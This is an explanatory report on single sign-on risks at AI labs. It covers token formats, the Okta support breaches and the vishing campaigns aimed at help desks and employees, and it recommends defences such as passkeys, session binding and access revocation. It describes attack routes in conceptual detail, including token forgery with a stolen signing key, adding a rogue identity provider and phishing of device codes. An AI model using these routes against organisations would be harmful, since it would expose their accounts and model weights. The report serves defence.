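# Identity providers and single sign-on as single points of failure for AI labs

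## How single sign-on works and why it concentrates risk

Single sign-on lets a person open many applications with one login. An employee proves who they are to one system, the identity provider, which issues a signed statement of their identity. The organisation's email, code repository, payroll system and cloud consoles trust that statement and let the employee in. Applications that do this are called relying applications. "Log in with Google" buttons on public websites work the same way. *OrionLink* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 45,000 of the million most popular sites depend on large identity providers such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

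Whoever controls an identity provider, or can forge its statements about who a user is, can enter every application that trusts it. At a company that trains frontier AI models, those applications may include the systems that store the models, and the company cannot undo the theft of a model. Whether a thief can reach the models depends on which part of the login system they have stolen.

### One login, step by step

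Suppose an engineer opens the company's code repository in the morning. Under OpenID Connect, the login standard that Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2*, define, a typical login runs like this:

1. The repository finds no session for this browser and redirects it to the identity provider. The redirect carries the repository's identifier, a return address that must exactly match one on file at the provider, and often a random value, the nonce.
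2. The identity provider asks for a password and a second factor, such as a hardware security key. The standard leaves the method entirely to the provider, so the repository gets whatever strength of login the provider enforces.
3. The provider stores a session cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that the browser sends back on every later visit. This cookie makes the sign-on "single". When the engineer opens the payroll system an hour later, the provider recognises the cookie and asks for nothing.
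4. The provider sends the browser back to the repository with an authorization code, a short string that the repository can exchange for tokens. A token is a piece of data, usually signed and time-limited, that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission.
5. The repository's server contacts the provider directly, authenticates with its own secret and trades in the code. It receives an ID token, which is the provider's signed assertion about who logged in, and an access token, which lets it fetch data such as the engineer's profile. It may also receive a refresh token, a long-lived token for obtaining new access tokens without another login. In the standard's own example the access token lasts 3,600 seconds.
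6. The repository checks the ID token and starts a session of its own, normally with a second cookie.

At the end of this process, the browser holds two cookies, the repository's server holds the tokens, and only the identity provider has seen the password. Sakimura and colleagues explain that using an authorization code keeps the tokens out of the browser, where malicious software might read them. It doesn't protect the cookies, which have to be stored in the browser. The login session can also continue long after the ID token expires.

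### SAML, OpenID Connect and OAuth

Three standards carry most of this traffic, and people often confuse them.

SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) is the oldest of these standards. Browsers never send one domain's cookies to another domain, so early single sign-on products needed proprietary methods to carry a login from one company's site to another's. *Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) V2.0 Technical Overview* (Ragouzis, Hughes and colleagues, 2008) presents SAML as the vendor-neutral replacement for those methods. The identity provider writes an XML document called an assertion, which might state that the user is John Doe, give his email address, and record that he logged in with a password. In the common arrangement, the browser carries the signed assertion to the application.

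OAuth lets an outside application obtain limited access to someone's data, using an access token, without learning their password. It is a system for granting permission, not for logging in. Sakimura and colleagues write that OAuth on its own is "incapable of providing information about the authentication of an End-User".

OpenID Connect adds that missing information. It is a thin layer on top of OAuth whose main addition is the ID token.

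A stolen OAuth access token gives a thief direct access to data even when nobody is logging in, whereas a SAML assertion or an ID token logs a particular person in to a particular application once.

### What the application checks

An ID token has three parts: a header naming the signature method, a set of fields called claims, and the signature. The claims are ordinary text. A token for the engineer above might contain these:

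```
{
  "iss": "login.lab.example",
  "sub": "24817",
  "aud": "code-repository",
  "nonce": "k7Qz-93fA",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796462100
}
```

The issuer (in practice a full https address) is the identity provider, the subject is the engineer's permanent identifier with that provider, and the audience is the application the provider made the token for. The last two numbers are when the token was issued and when it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970, so this token is valid for fifteen minutes.

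Each check on these fields counters a known attack. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025), the federation volume from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), pairs the attacks with countermeasures, and the OpenID Connect standard requires applications to use most of those countermeasures.

| Part of the token | What the application checks | What the check prevents |
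|---|---|---|
| Signature | It verifies against the provider's public key | Someone invents a token or alters a real one |
| Issuer | It exactly matches the provider the application has on file | Another provider's token passes as this one's |
| Audience | It contains the application's own identifier | A token for one application works at another |
| Expiry | The current time is earlier | An intercepted token stays useful |
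| Nonce | It equals the value the application sent in step 1 | An attacker swaps in a token from a different login |

Identity providers assign subject identifiers independently, so two providers may give the same identifier to different people. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements* therefore say that applications must never read a subject identifier without its issuer.

Even if an application runs every check, it can confirm only that a statement came from its identity provider recently and unaltered, not that the statement is true. One of NIST's examples of fabrication is a compromised identity provider issuing an assertion for someone who never logged in. The countermeasures in the same guidance are a signature, an authenticated connection to the provider and an unguessable identifier inside the assertion. None would catch this, because the compromised provider supplies all three.

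### Why organisations centralise, and what it costs

The case for single sign-on is strong, mostly because of security. If forty applications each run their own login, the security team has to set up strong second factors forty times, and attackers will use the weakest login. With one identity provider, the team does this once. When an employee leaves, an administrator disables one account instead of having to find and disable forty. Login records are also collected in one place, where the team can review them. Single sign-on is also cheaper because, as Ragouzis and colleagues note, individual services no longer have to collect and maintain passwords and identity data.

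Single sign-on can also help contain a breach. People reuse passwords, so a thief who breaks into one application often gets passwords that work on several others. In federation, one system is configured to trust another and accept the tokens it issues. NIST's *C.4 Guidance for Identity Providers*, from an earlier edition of its guidelines, notes that this keeps the compromise of one relying application from spreading to the rest. That is right about passwords, but an application that holds access or refresh tokens for other services can still leak those.

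The same guidance calls the identity provider the "linchpin" of the network. A relying application does not verify passwords or security keys itself, so it has no independent evidence to check the provider's statements against, and every failure of the provider affects it too. If the provider goes down, people cannot log in, and an intruder who takes it over can log in to every application that relies on it. NIST warns that a successful attack on the identity provider can spread to all of these applications, and advises that they keep their own monitoring to detect malicious accounts independently. An organisation that centralised to avoid running security separately in each application may well not have set up that monitoring.

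Some applications connect to identity providers through an identity broker, a service that stands between the application and several providers and reissues their tokens. Fang and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement study in which about a quarter of websites with single sign-on used one. Each broker adds another party whose failure can also affect the application. In 2023, for instance, attackers got into the customer-support system of Okta, which sells identity services to other companies, and the exposed files contained session cookies and tokens.

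Centralising login replaces many small, fairly likely breaches with one large, less likely one. For most companies that is a good trade because they can recover from the large breach, however painfully, but it looks worse where the loss is permanent.

### Four things an attacker may hold

Stolen and forged tokens are now a bigger worry than stolen passwords. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft, observes that recent incidents at major cloud providers centred on stealing, altering or forging tokens and assertions. NIST (2026) announced the report's release in September. A thief with a token or cookie from a completed login doesn't need to log in, so the strength of the second factor no longer matters. What the thief can then do depends on which token or cookie they hold.

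In the most common case, an attacker copies a user's session cookie, from step 3, to another machine. The attacker can then open whatever that user can open for as long as the session lasts, and the identity provider doesn't ask for a password because the cookie records that someone has already given one. A relying application can require a fresh login before anything sensitive and can check the time of the last login in the token, but the standard makes this optional. If the attacker has only the cookie for one application, from step 6, the damage is normally limited to that application. Even an ordinary account can do more harm than people expect, according to *Single Sign-On Or Single Point of Failure?*, a 2024 post by the security firm Doyensec about its research with Teleport, which sells access-control software.

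An attacker who takes over an administrator's session at the identity provider can change the access rules as well as use the applications. Depending on the administrator's role, the attacker can reset another employee's second factor, create accounts, give an account access to new applications, or make the provider trust an outside identity system that they run. Any of these can let the attacker log in as someone else. The attacker has to make these changes through the provider, which normally records them.

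The identity provider signs its tokens with a private key called the signing key. Anyone with a copy of this key can forge a token for any user, including administrators, without having an account, and the signature will verify. The provider is not involved in the forgery, so it does not appear in the provider's login records. Resetting every password in the company does not stop the forger, who keeps access until applications stop trusting the key.

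How much access a stolen key gives depends partly on how many applications, and how many separate customers of a cloud provider, trust it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend keeping that scope narrow. It also depends on how applications receive their tokens. If an application collects its ID token directly from the provider, as in step 5, a forger has no obvious way to submit a fake. Sakimura and colleagues even let such an application rely on the authenticated connection instead of checking the signature. An application that takes a SAML assertion from the browser lacks this protection, as does a programming interface that accepts a signed access token from any caller.

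An OAuth integration is an outside application, such as a meeting summariser or a sales assistant, that uses tokens granted by the organisation to act on its data. These are usually bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it without logging in or passing a second factor. A stolen token gives access only to what the organisation granted, but that may include every mailbox or every customer record. A thief who also has a usable refresh token can keep renewing the access until somebody revokes it. Vendors often store the tokens on their own servers, where the organisation cannot monitor them.

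### Model weights and the five security levels

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that encode what the model can do. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singles them out because they hold the results of nearly all the expensive work on a model in one set of files. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By comparison, it puts the computing cost of running such a model at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. A thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

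A company can cancel a stolen cookie, revoke a refresh token and replace a signing key, but it cannot recall model weights once a thief has copied them. The thief can then run the model without restrictions or monitoring, and can copy it again. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which outsiders irreversibly obtained one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Size offers some protection, since frontier weights run to terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block. An intruder who enters the weights environment, meaning the storage, training and inference systems that can read the weights in usable form, may therefore still fail to get the weights out.

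RAND grades protection from SL1 to SL5 by the attacker that a system can withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What the system can likely stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort |
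| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top such institutions (a claim that need only be plausible) | The most capable states, on the few operations they care most about |

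RAND offers the scale as a calibration tool, not a compliance standard. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

RAND lists single sign-on at SL1, alongside multifactor authentication, as something any organisation should have. It does not include insiders in its threat model until SL3, where it notes that defences against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who can pass for them. An attacker with an employee's working session cookie is such an outsider, so a lab that has reached only SL2 has not yet planned for this kind of attack.

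## Takeover of the identity provider through support desks and administrators

In the autumn of 2023, an intruder used Okta's customer support system to hijack login sessions at five of its customers. That system is separate from the service that logs those customers' employees in, which the intruder did not breach. Support staff need to see into accounts and let people back into them, and attackers have repeatedly tried to exploit these powers at identity providers and at the companies that use them.

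### The Okta support breach of 2023

An intruder broke into Okta's support case system with the password of a service account, which is an account that software uses instead of a person. This one could view and update customers' support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved to that profile. Bradbury (2023), Okta's chief security officer, thinks in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that the intruder most likely got the password by compromising the employee's personal Google account or a personal device.

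Some of the cases had browser recordings attached. Okta's support staff ask customers who report a fault for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, which lets an engineer replay what the browser did. Bradbury's *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* warns that these files can contain the cookies and session tokens of the person who made the recording. Many of the people who file tickets about a company's identity provider are its administrators, so the support system was a good place to look for administrators' sessions.

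The intruder read files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total. The dates below come from Okta's timeline, except the date of Cloudflare's discovery, which comes from Cloudflare.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 September | The intruder enters the support system |
| 29 September | 1Password, which makes a password manager, reports suspicious activity; Okta suspects malware or phishing at 1Password |
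| 2 October | BeyondTrust, a security company, reports suspicious activity too |
| 12 October | A third customer does the same |
| 13 October | BeyondTrust gives Okta an IP address that the intruder used |
| 16 October | Okta searches for that address and finds the service account |
| 17 October | Okta disables the account and revokes the tokens in the files it knows the intruder read |
| 18 October | Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, finds an intruder in its Okta tenant |
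| 19 October | Okta finds more stolen files, revokes those tokens and alerts its customers |

Okta investigated for 14 days without noticing the intruder's downloads. Its support system logs one type of event when someone opens an attachment from inside a support case, and another type, with a different record number, when someone goes directly to the Files tab, as the intruder did. Okta's investigators had started from the cases and read the logs linked to them, so they did not see the downloads. They found them only after a customer gave them an IP address to search for.

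Okta's logs also lacked the intruder's final hours, so the first round of revocations on 17 October was incomplete. Cloudflare probably fell into that gap. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, trace the attack to a session token in a support ticket that a Cloudflare employee had filed. The session had administrative privileges, and the intruder compromised two employee accounts in Cloudflare's Okta tenant. Cloudflare noticed more than 24 hours before Okta told it anything, and shut the intruder out before they reached customer data or the production network. (It did not replace every credential exposed in the theft, and an intruder later used some of them.)

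In late November, Okta disclosed that the theft was larger than it had first reported. The intruder had taken the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. *October Customer Support Security Incident* (Bradbury, 2023) describes how staff discovered this by re-running the reports that the intruder had downloaded. One report produced a smaller file than the logs showed, but the sizes roughly matched when staff removed the report's filters. Only some customers were unaffected, including those in Okta's high-security US government environments, which have a separate support system.

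For 99.6% of the people on the list, the only contact details were a name and an email address. The list still amounts to a directory of who runs Okta at thousands of companies, which would be useful to someone planning to phone administrators. Bradbury warned customers to expect such attempts and advised their help desks to check people visually before resetting a password or second factor on a privileged account.

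### The 2022 intrusion through a contractor

The extortion group Lapsus$ had already broken into Okta's support operation in January 2022, through an outside contractor that supplied support staff. Cloudflare was an Okta customer then too, and Zaman and colleagues say that Cloudflare's hardware security keys stopped the attack.

Cloudflare recommended the same keys to everyone in 2023, but they had not kept out the second intruder, who used a stolen session that was already logged in. Cloudflare's own monitoring limited the damage that time. Okta has since let customers tie administrators' sessions to a network, which makes a stolen session harder to use from another network.

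### What an administrator can change

An intruder with an administrator's session can create accounts, reactivate old users, reset second factors, override the policy that requires a second factor, and assign applications. Zaman and colleagues included all of these in a list of events they urged Okta customers to watch for after the 2023 breach.

Some of these actions are easy to notice. If an intruder clears a researcher's security key and enrols their own, the researcher's key stops working and the researcher complains, perhaps within the hour. Assigning a new application to an account the intruder already controls is harder to notice because it locks nobody out. The application may still keep its own list of who can read what, so an intruder who can open it can't always read the data.

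The most far-reaching change an intruder with administrator rights can make is to add a second identity provider. A company that buys another can use this arrangement, called inbound federation, to let the new staff keep logging in at their old provider. It configures its own provider to accept the old one's statements about who they are. An intruder can set up the same arrangement with a provider they run themselves, then log in there as a user whose name matches a real employee's. The company's provider accepts the statement, treats the intruder as that employee and issues its own tokens.

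An intruder who adds an identity provider can sign in as almost anyone in the directory without that person's password or security key. Relying applications can't detect this because the tokens they receive are genuine. Resetting passwords doesn't end the access, which lasts until someone finds and removes the added provider.

In August 2023, a few weeks before its own support breach, Okta warned customers that callers had persuaded help desks to reset the second factors of top-level administrators. The callers had then used those administrators' accounts to add an identity provider.

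Defenders have one good chance to catch an attacker adding an outside identity provider, in the logs of the company's own provider. Most companies rarely add one, so alerting on every addition creates little extra work. An AI lab could also require two people to approve each addition, and could limit any outside provider to authenticating a named group that excludes administrators and everyone with access to the weights environment.

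### Phone calls to help desks and employees

Attackers call a help desk and pretend to be an employee who has lost access, or call an employee and pretend to be the help desk. Most of the recent campaigns that Okta describes are of the second kind. For calls to help desks, VPNCentral's *Attackers are skipping phishing emails and going straight after Okta access*, which draws on research by the security firm LevelBlue, lists the usual aims as resetting the second factor, adding a new authenticator or recovering a password.

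Phone-based attacks grew out of text-message phishing. In mid-2022, according to Krebs on Security's *How 1-Time Passcodes Became a Corporate Liability* (2022), attackers texted staff at customer-support and outsourcing firms about a change to their work schedule, with a link to a copy of their employer's Okta login page. The page immediately forwarded each password and one-time code to the attackers, who could then log in before the code expired. A live caller can also improvise when the employee hesitates.

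Much of the phone-based attack activity since 2025 goes under the name ShinyHunters, which the security firm Huntress describes as a loose criminal ecosystem more than an organisation. In May 2025, its callers were persuading employees to connect a malicious app to their company's Salesforce portal (Krebs on Security, 2025). By January 2026, callers using the name were going after single sign-on accounts at Okta, Google and Microsoft, according to ZeroFox's *Possible ShinyHunter SSO Phishing Campaign Identified* (2026). These accounts are more useful to an attacker because they give access to whatever the employee can open, not just Salesforce data. *ShinyHunters Fast-Tracks SaaS Access with Subdomain Impersonation*, by Feminella and Xiang of the security company ReliaQuest, adds that the group was recruiting more callers and was probably searching records from earlier thefts for believable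 stories and people to call next.

The newest name is INCEPTION, a leak site that appeared in mid-November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026), Okta ties the site to a group of callers the company has tracked since March, whose victims' data used to appear on the ShinyHunters site. INCEPTION denies the connection (Reyes, *Inception Extortion Gang Runs Vishing Campaign on SSO*, 2026). By 25 November it had named seven US companies, including the chipmaker AMD, but none had confirmed a breach, according to ThreatRoundup's *Inception Crew Phones Staff Onto Fake ‘Legal’ Okta Logins* (2026).

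The group's method is better documented than its membership. KBY Technologies' *Okta*, a summary of advisories from Okta and two other security companies, describes how a caller poses as support staff and tells an employee that they urgently need to reset a password. The caller directs the employee to a web address made from the company's name and the word "legal", which the group often registers on the day of the campaign or the day before. After the page collects the password, the caller persuades the employee to read out a one-time code or approve a prompt on their phone. The attackers send no email, so email filters can't detect the attack. The fake address sends visitors who aren't targets to the company's real login page, so it looks harmless to a security scanner.

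### Which login methods resist the callers

In October 2026, Okta published data on how often different kinds of account takeover occur. It concluded that attackers may be using AI more but still care most about subverting identity controls (Geller, 2026, *AI underscores singular importance of phishing-resistant authentication, Okta says*). A second Okta report published that day covered attackers' attempts to bypass strong authentication. Okta's analyses of individual campaigns show why the login method matters so much.

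| What the company relies on | What the caller asks the employee to do | Does the attack work? |
|---|---|---|
| One-time code, by text message or app | Read it out or type it into the fake page | Yes |
| Approval prompt on a phone | Approve it, entering a number from the fake page if necessary | Yes |
| Passkey, hardware security key or Okta FastPass, required by policy | Nothing the employee does on the fake page gives the caller a usable login | No |
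| Passkey for daily login, but a code or prompt for resets | Approve a password reset | Yes, through the reset |

A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays with the employee's device or password manager and works only on the website that registered it. The browser ties each response to the address of the page that is actually open, so a response made for a fake address won't work at the real one. Even an employee who believes the caller can't hand over a working login this way. Okta's login app, FastPass, has the same property. Okta has an interest in the finding because it sells FastPass, but the technical explanation also applies to competing products. ReversingLabs, which studied the INCEPTION pages separately, gives the same advice.

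The protection depends on policy as well as equipment. Okta's *Threat actors* describes pages where attackers tell employees that their security key is defective, hoping they will pick a weaker method. This works only if the employee has a weaker method enrolled and the company still accepts it. Many companies still accept weak methods. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by Okta and Yubico, which makes security keys, in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys but 43% still logged in to work with passwords.

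### Resets and enrolment

As companies require passkeys, attackers have shifted to targeting employees when they don't have one available. Okta's threat researchers reported in mid-2026 that a growing number of attacks trick people into approving a password reset or the enrolment of a new authenticator. One group, active since at least June 2026, seems not to need a fake website. It looks for companies with a public "forgot password" link, checks which proofs of identity the reset will accept, and triggers the reset while talking to the employee, who approves it.

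Another group uses the move to passkeys as its pretext. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) analyzes the software behind calls that told Microsoft 365 users to register a passkey. An operator watches the employee's progress in real time and chooses which fake page to show next. Once the employee has approved the attacker's login, more fake pages keep them busy with a meaningless "recovery key" while the attacker probably registers their own passkey on the real account. Microsoft then emails the employee that a new passkey has been added, which the employee mistakes for confirmation of the one they think they just created.

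When Okta published the analysis in July, it had not seen this group compromise Microsoft accounts directly. By September, Microsoft was describing passkey-themed attacks that had compromised cloud accounts and led to data theft, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026). Once an attacker has enrolled a passkey, it works as well as the employee's, so a strong login method offers no protection.

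Okta's strongest recommended setup closes both routes. Each employee starts with a physical security key that the company has registered in advance, and must use a phishing-resistant method to add or change any other sign-in method. Employees enrol more than one device, so someone who loses a laptop doesn't have to call the help desk, and the company can remove the "forgot password" link from its login page. For the rare cases in which an employee still gets locked out, Okta suggests checking their government ID and testing that they are live on camera.

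Okta's *Require phishing-resistant authenticator to enroll additional authenticators* describes one of its older safeguards, which does not apply to users who have no phishing-resistant method yet, such as new staff. They can keep using a weak authenticator to add others. A lab is small enough to hand every new employee a security key in person. It could also always refuse to reset an administrator's account over the phone, though a few people would occasionally have to travel to the office.

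### Whether a specialist provider is safer

Security incidents involving Okta in 2022 and 2023 make it reasonable to ask whether a company should entrust its logins to Okta or a similar provider. Beyond Identity's *Okta Cyber Trust Report* lists a series of incidents, including two thefts of source code in late 2022. The breaches of Okta on the list did happen, but Beyond Identity is a competitor, and its list also includes attacks on Okta's customers.

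An ordinary company still has fairly good reason to use a specialist identity provider. The 2023 breach affected 134 customers, under 1% of Okta's total, so Okta had more than 13,400 customers. The intruder hijacked sessions at fewer than one in 2,600 of them. A specialist can also spot attack campaigns forming across thousands of customers and warn the next target, and it can force improvements that customers put off. In late 2023, 94% of Okta's customers required a second factor for their administrators. Okta made a second factor compulsory for access to its administrator console in 2024, and SC Media reports that adoption among customers' administrators had reached 100% by August 2025.

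Okta's chief executive, McKinnon, also claims that the company's own security has improved. McKinnon says that when someone stole Okta's tokens in a supply-chain attack that hit much of the industry, the tokens were useless because Okta had restricted them to particular IP addresses. This is Okta's account of its own success, but restricting tokens this way is a sound precaution.

A company running its own identity provider would have avoided the weakness exploited in 2023, because no outside support desk would have held its recordings. It would still be exposed to the phone calls, since a caller can ask for a password reset no matter who owns the server. The INCEPTION pages imitate NetIQ, login software that companies can run themselves, as well as Okta. The company would also have to patch the software, protect the signing keys and detect intruders, all of which need specialists on call.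 Track records can't show which option is safer, because a breach at a provider with thousands of customers becomes public, while a company that loses control of its own login server may never disclose it.

The average risk is a poor guide for an AI lab. Three of the five victims have been named (1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare), and all three sell security products. The intruder presumably chose them for the access they could provide, and a lab would be targeted for the same reason. All three also detected the intruder themselves, whereas most customers would have had to wait for Okta to notify them. A lab with a security team that good might be able to run its own identity provider well. Otherwise, it is probably better off with a specialist. A lab that uses a specialist should assume that attackers could get in through the vendor's support staff, their contractors or anything the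 lab's own administrators upload, and should give none of these a path to the model weights.

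## Stolen sessions, device-bound tokens and continuous access checks

Even the strongest login doesn't protect the session that follows it, because an attacker can copy the cookie or token that the login produced. Identity providers have two main defences. They can tie a session to one device, so a copy doesn't work elsewhere, and they can end a session early when they learn of a problem.

### How attackers steal sessions

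Session theft usually starts with malware that an employee downloads by mistake, according to *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), a post on Google's security blog. The malware copies cookies from the browser's files and memory, or waits to capture new ones when the employee next logs in to something, and sends them to the attacker, who may sell them. Ackerman and colleagues say that no operating system can reliably prevent this with software alone. The browser has to read its own cookies, and malware with enough access to the machine can read them too.

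A phishing page can also steal a session by relaying what the employee types to the real login page and keeping the cookie that comes back. Passkeys stop this, but they don't stop device code phishing, which abuses a login method meant for equipment without a keyboard, such as a meeting-room screen. The screen shows a short code, and the user enters it on the provider's real login page from a laptop. An attacker can start that process on their own machine and persuade an employee to enter the code. The provider then sends the tokens to the attacker. Microsoft recommends blocking this login method wherever possible.

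Some tokens leak without any attack on the employee. Microsoft mentions copies taken from network proxies, routers and server logs, and tokens also leaked this way through browser recordings in the 2023 Okta breach.

Session theft still makes up a small share of attempted attacks on cloud identities. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a white paper from the German security company ERNW, puts traditional password attacks at about 97% of the total. But most of those are automated guesses that a second factor stops, so the figure is weak evidence of which method gets into a well-defended company.

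### Proof of possession, step by step

Unlike a bearer token, a token with proof of possession works only if the sender also has a private key, which never leaves the device. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define one way to do this for OAuth tokens:

1. The engineer's app creates a key pair. It keeps the private key, ideally in hardware that won't release it, and can show the public key to anyone.
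2. The app asks the identity provider for a token. It attaches the public key and a short signed message, the proof, which shows that it has the matching private key.
3. The provider checks the signature and issues an access token tied to that public key, usually by putting a fingerprint of the key inside the token. If the app runs on the user's own device and has no secret of its own, the provider ties the refresh token to the key as well.
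4. The app signs a new proof for every request it makes and sends it along with the token.
5. The server receiving the request checks that the key in the proof matches the one in the token, and that the app made the proof for this particular request.

The contents of a proof might look like this:

```
{
  "jti": "p4Wn-71cLq",
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "code.lab.example/projects",
  "iat": 1796461260,
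  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
}
```

Each signed proof contains a unique identifier, the type of request, the address it goes to (in practice a full https address), the time of signing and a hash of the token. Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it, because they can't sign a proof. A copied proof is also of little use, because it works for only one address and one type of request, it expires quickly, and the server can reject an identifier it has already seen.

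Malicious code running inside a web application can get around the time limit by signing proofs dated in the future and sending them to the attacker to use later. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent random value that the server chose, but the standard makes this optional.

Binding and passkeys protect against different thefts, so a company needs both.

| How the attacker gets the session | Does a passkey stop it? | Does binding stop it? |
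|---|---|---|
| Malware copies a cookie or token | No | Yes, if the thief uses the copy on another machine |
| Relay phishing page | Yes | Only if the provider insists on a registered device |
| Device code phishing | No | Only if the provider insists on a registered device |
| Token left in a log or recording | No | Yes |

In both kinds of phishing, the attacker's machine completes the login. If any machine can create a key, the provider will bind the session to the attacker's key.

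### Four ways to bind a session

DPoP adds its proof to each web request. An older standard, RFC 8705, uses the encrypted connection instead. The app presents a certificate when it connects, the token contains a fingerprint of that certificate, and the server checks that the two match. This suits server software that already has certificates. Fett and colleagues say it works poorly in browsers, where handling certificates is a bad experience for users. They designed DPoP partly for those cases.

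Unlike those two standards, Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which Google designed with Microsoft's help, protects the ordinary cookies that keep people logged in to websites. When someone logs in, Chrome creates a key pair in the computer's security chip and gives the website the public key. The website then issues short-lived cookies, and to get each new one, Chrome has to prove that it still has the private key. A stolen cookie works until it expires, but the thief can't renew it.

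Chrome for Windows gained DBSC in early 2026, and in April Google said macOS would follow. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that the feature was on by default for Google accounts and that administrators could not turn it off. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" in protected sessions but give no figure.

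Other websites have to add support themselves. This is a particular problem for single sign-on, because the identity provider and each relying application set their own cookies. If the identity provider adopts DBSC, it protects only its own cookie, and the code repository's cookie is still as easy to steal. Google is working on an extension that would tie the application's session to the same device key as the provider's.

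Microsoft's version, Token Protection, is part of Entra ID, its cloud identity provider. When an employee registers a device, Entra ID issues a primary refresh token, which the device can use to get access tokens for many applications. The token lasts 90 days, and Entra ID keeps renewing it while the employee uses the device. The device has to sign each use with a key stored on it, which most Windows machines keep in the security chip. With Token Protection on, Entra ID refuses ordinary refresh tokens for the applications the policy covers.

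The access tokens this process issues are still bearer tokens, so a thief can use a stolen one from another device until it expires, as ERNW points out. Coverage is also limited. According to Entra Diff's *Token Protection* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, in August 2026 Microsoft began listing the feature as generally available for native apps on Apple devices as well as Windows. In browsers it is a preview that protects only Azure Resource Manager, the interface for managing Microsoft's cloud servers and storage. Five web applications support the preview, and Microsoft says enforcing it blocks all others, including Power BI and Azure OpenAI Studio, from reaching that interface.

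| Method | What requires the private key | What a thief can still use | Support in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPoP | Every request | Nothing, if the key stays on the device | Each provider and application must add it; Entra ID doesn't use it |
| Certificate-bound tokens | Every connection | Nothing, if the key stays on the device | Best suited to server software; Entra ID doesn't use them |
| DBSC | Renewing a cookie | The current cookie, for a short time | Chrome on Windows, on sites that have added it |
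| Token Protection | Getting a new access token | The current access token | Native apps for Exchange, SharePoint and Teams; a few browser apps in preview |

ERNW also found that an attacker could partly bypass Token Protection under the settings Microsoft recommends, because those settings leave out browsers and unsupported device types. A company has to add separate rules that block unknown platforms and admit only devices it manages.

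### Revoking access before a token expires

If an employee's session is stolen, an administrator can revoke the employee's refresh tokens so that the thief can't get new access tokens. Any access token the thief already has keeps working, because the application checks its signature and expiry time locally, without contacting the identity provider. In Entra ID this gap lasts up to 90 minutes, according to ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026).

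The obvious fix is to make access tokens expire sooner. Microsoft tried this and found that it made applications slower and less reliable without removing the risk. Applications could also ask the provider about every token they receive, but Microsoft considers that too expensive at its scale. It settled on Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), in which Entra ID notifies applications when something happens to an account. Five events trigger a notice:

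- an administrator deletes or disables the account
- someone changes or resets the password
- an administrator turns on multifactor authentication for the user
- an administrator revokes the user's refresh tokens
- Microsoft's risk-detection service rates the user as high risk

Once the application has received the notice, it rejects the token the next time the thief presents it and sends the client back to Entra ID, which requires a new login. Some applications also enforce rules about which networks employees may connect from by checking the IP address of each request themselves.

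Microsoft says most events should take effect almost immediately but may take up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured the delays at the four services named in Microsoft's documentation, but it ran each test only three times, so the figures are rough.

| Event | SharePoint and Teams | Microsoft Graph | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator disables the account | 10–30 seconds | 20 seconds to 2 minutes | Up to 5 minutes |
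| Administrator resets the password | Mostly 20–40 seconds | Often 2–5 minutes | Often 2–5 minutes |
| Administrator revokes refresh tokens | Mostly 10–20 seconds | Mostly about 5 minutes | Mostly about 5 minutes |
| Risk service rates the user as high risk | About 2–3 minutes | Up to about 5 minutes | Mostly about 5 minutes |
| Request comes from a forbidden network | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

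Programs reach much of Microsoft's cloud through Microsoft Graph, so delays there matter more than elsewhere. Disabling the account seems to work faster there than revoking tokens. In earlier tests by the researcher Fabian Bader, which ERNW describes, disabling an account sometimes stopped even tokens that CAE doesn't cover. During an incident it makes sense to both disable the account and revoke its tokens. When the account is re-enabled, the change takes at least 15 minutes to reach the applications, but this is a minor drawback.

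The network check is the most useful of these controls because it works even if nobody has noticed the theft. It blocks a stolen token the first time a thief uses it from outside the permitted network, though the token still works from inside.

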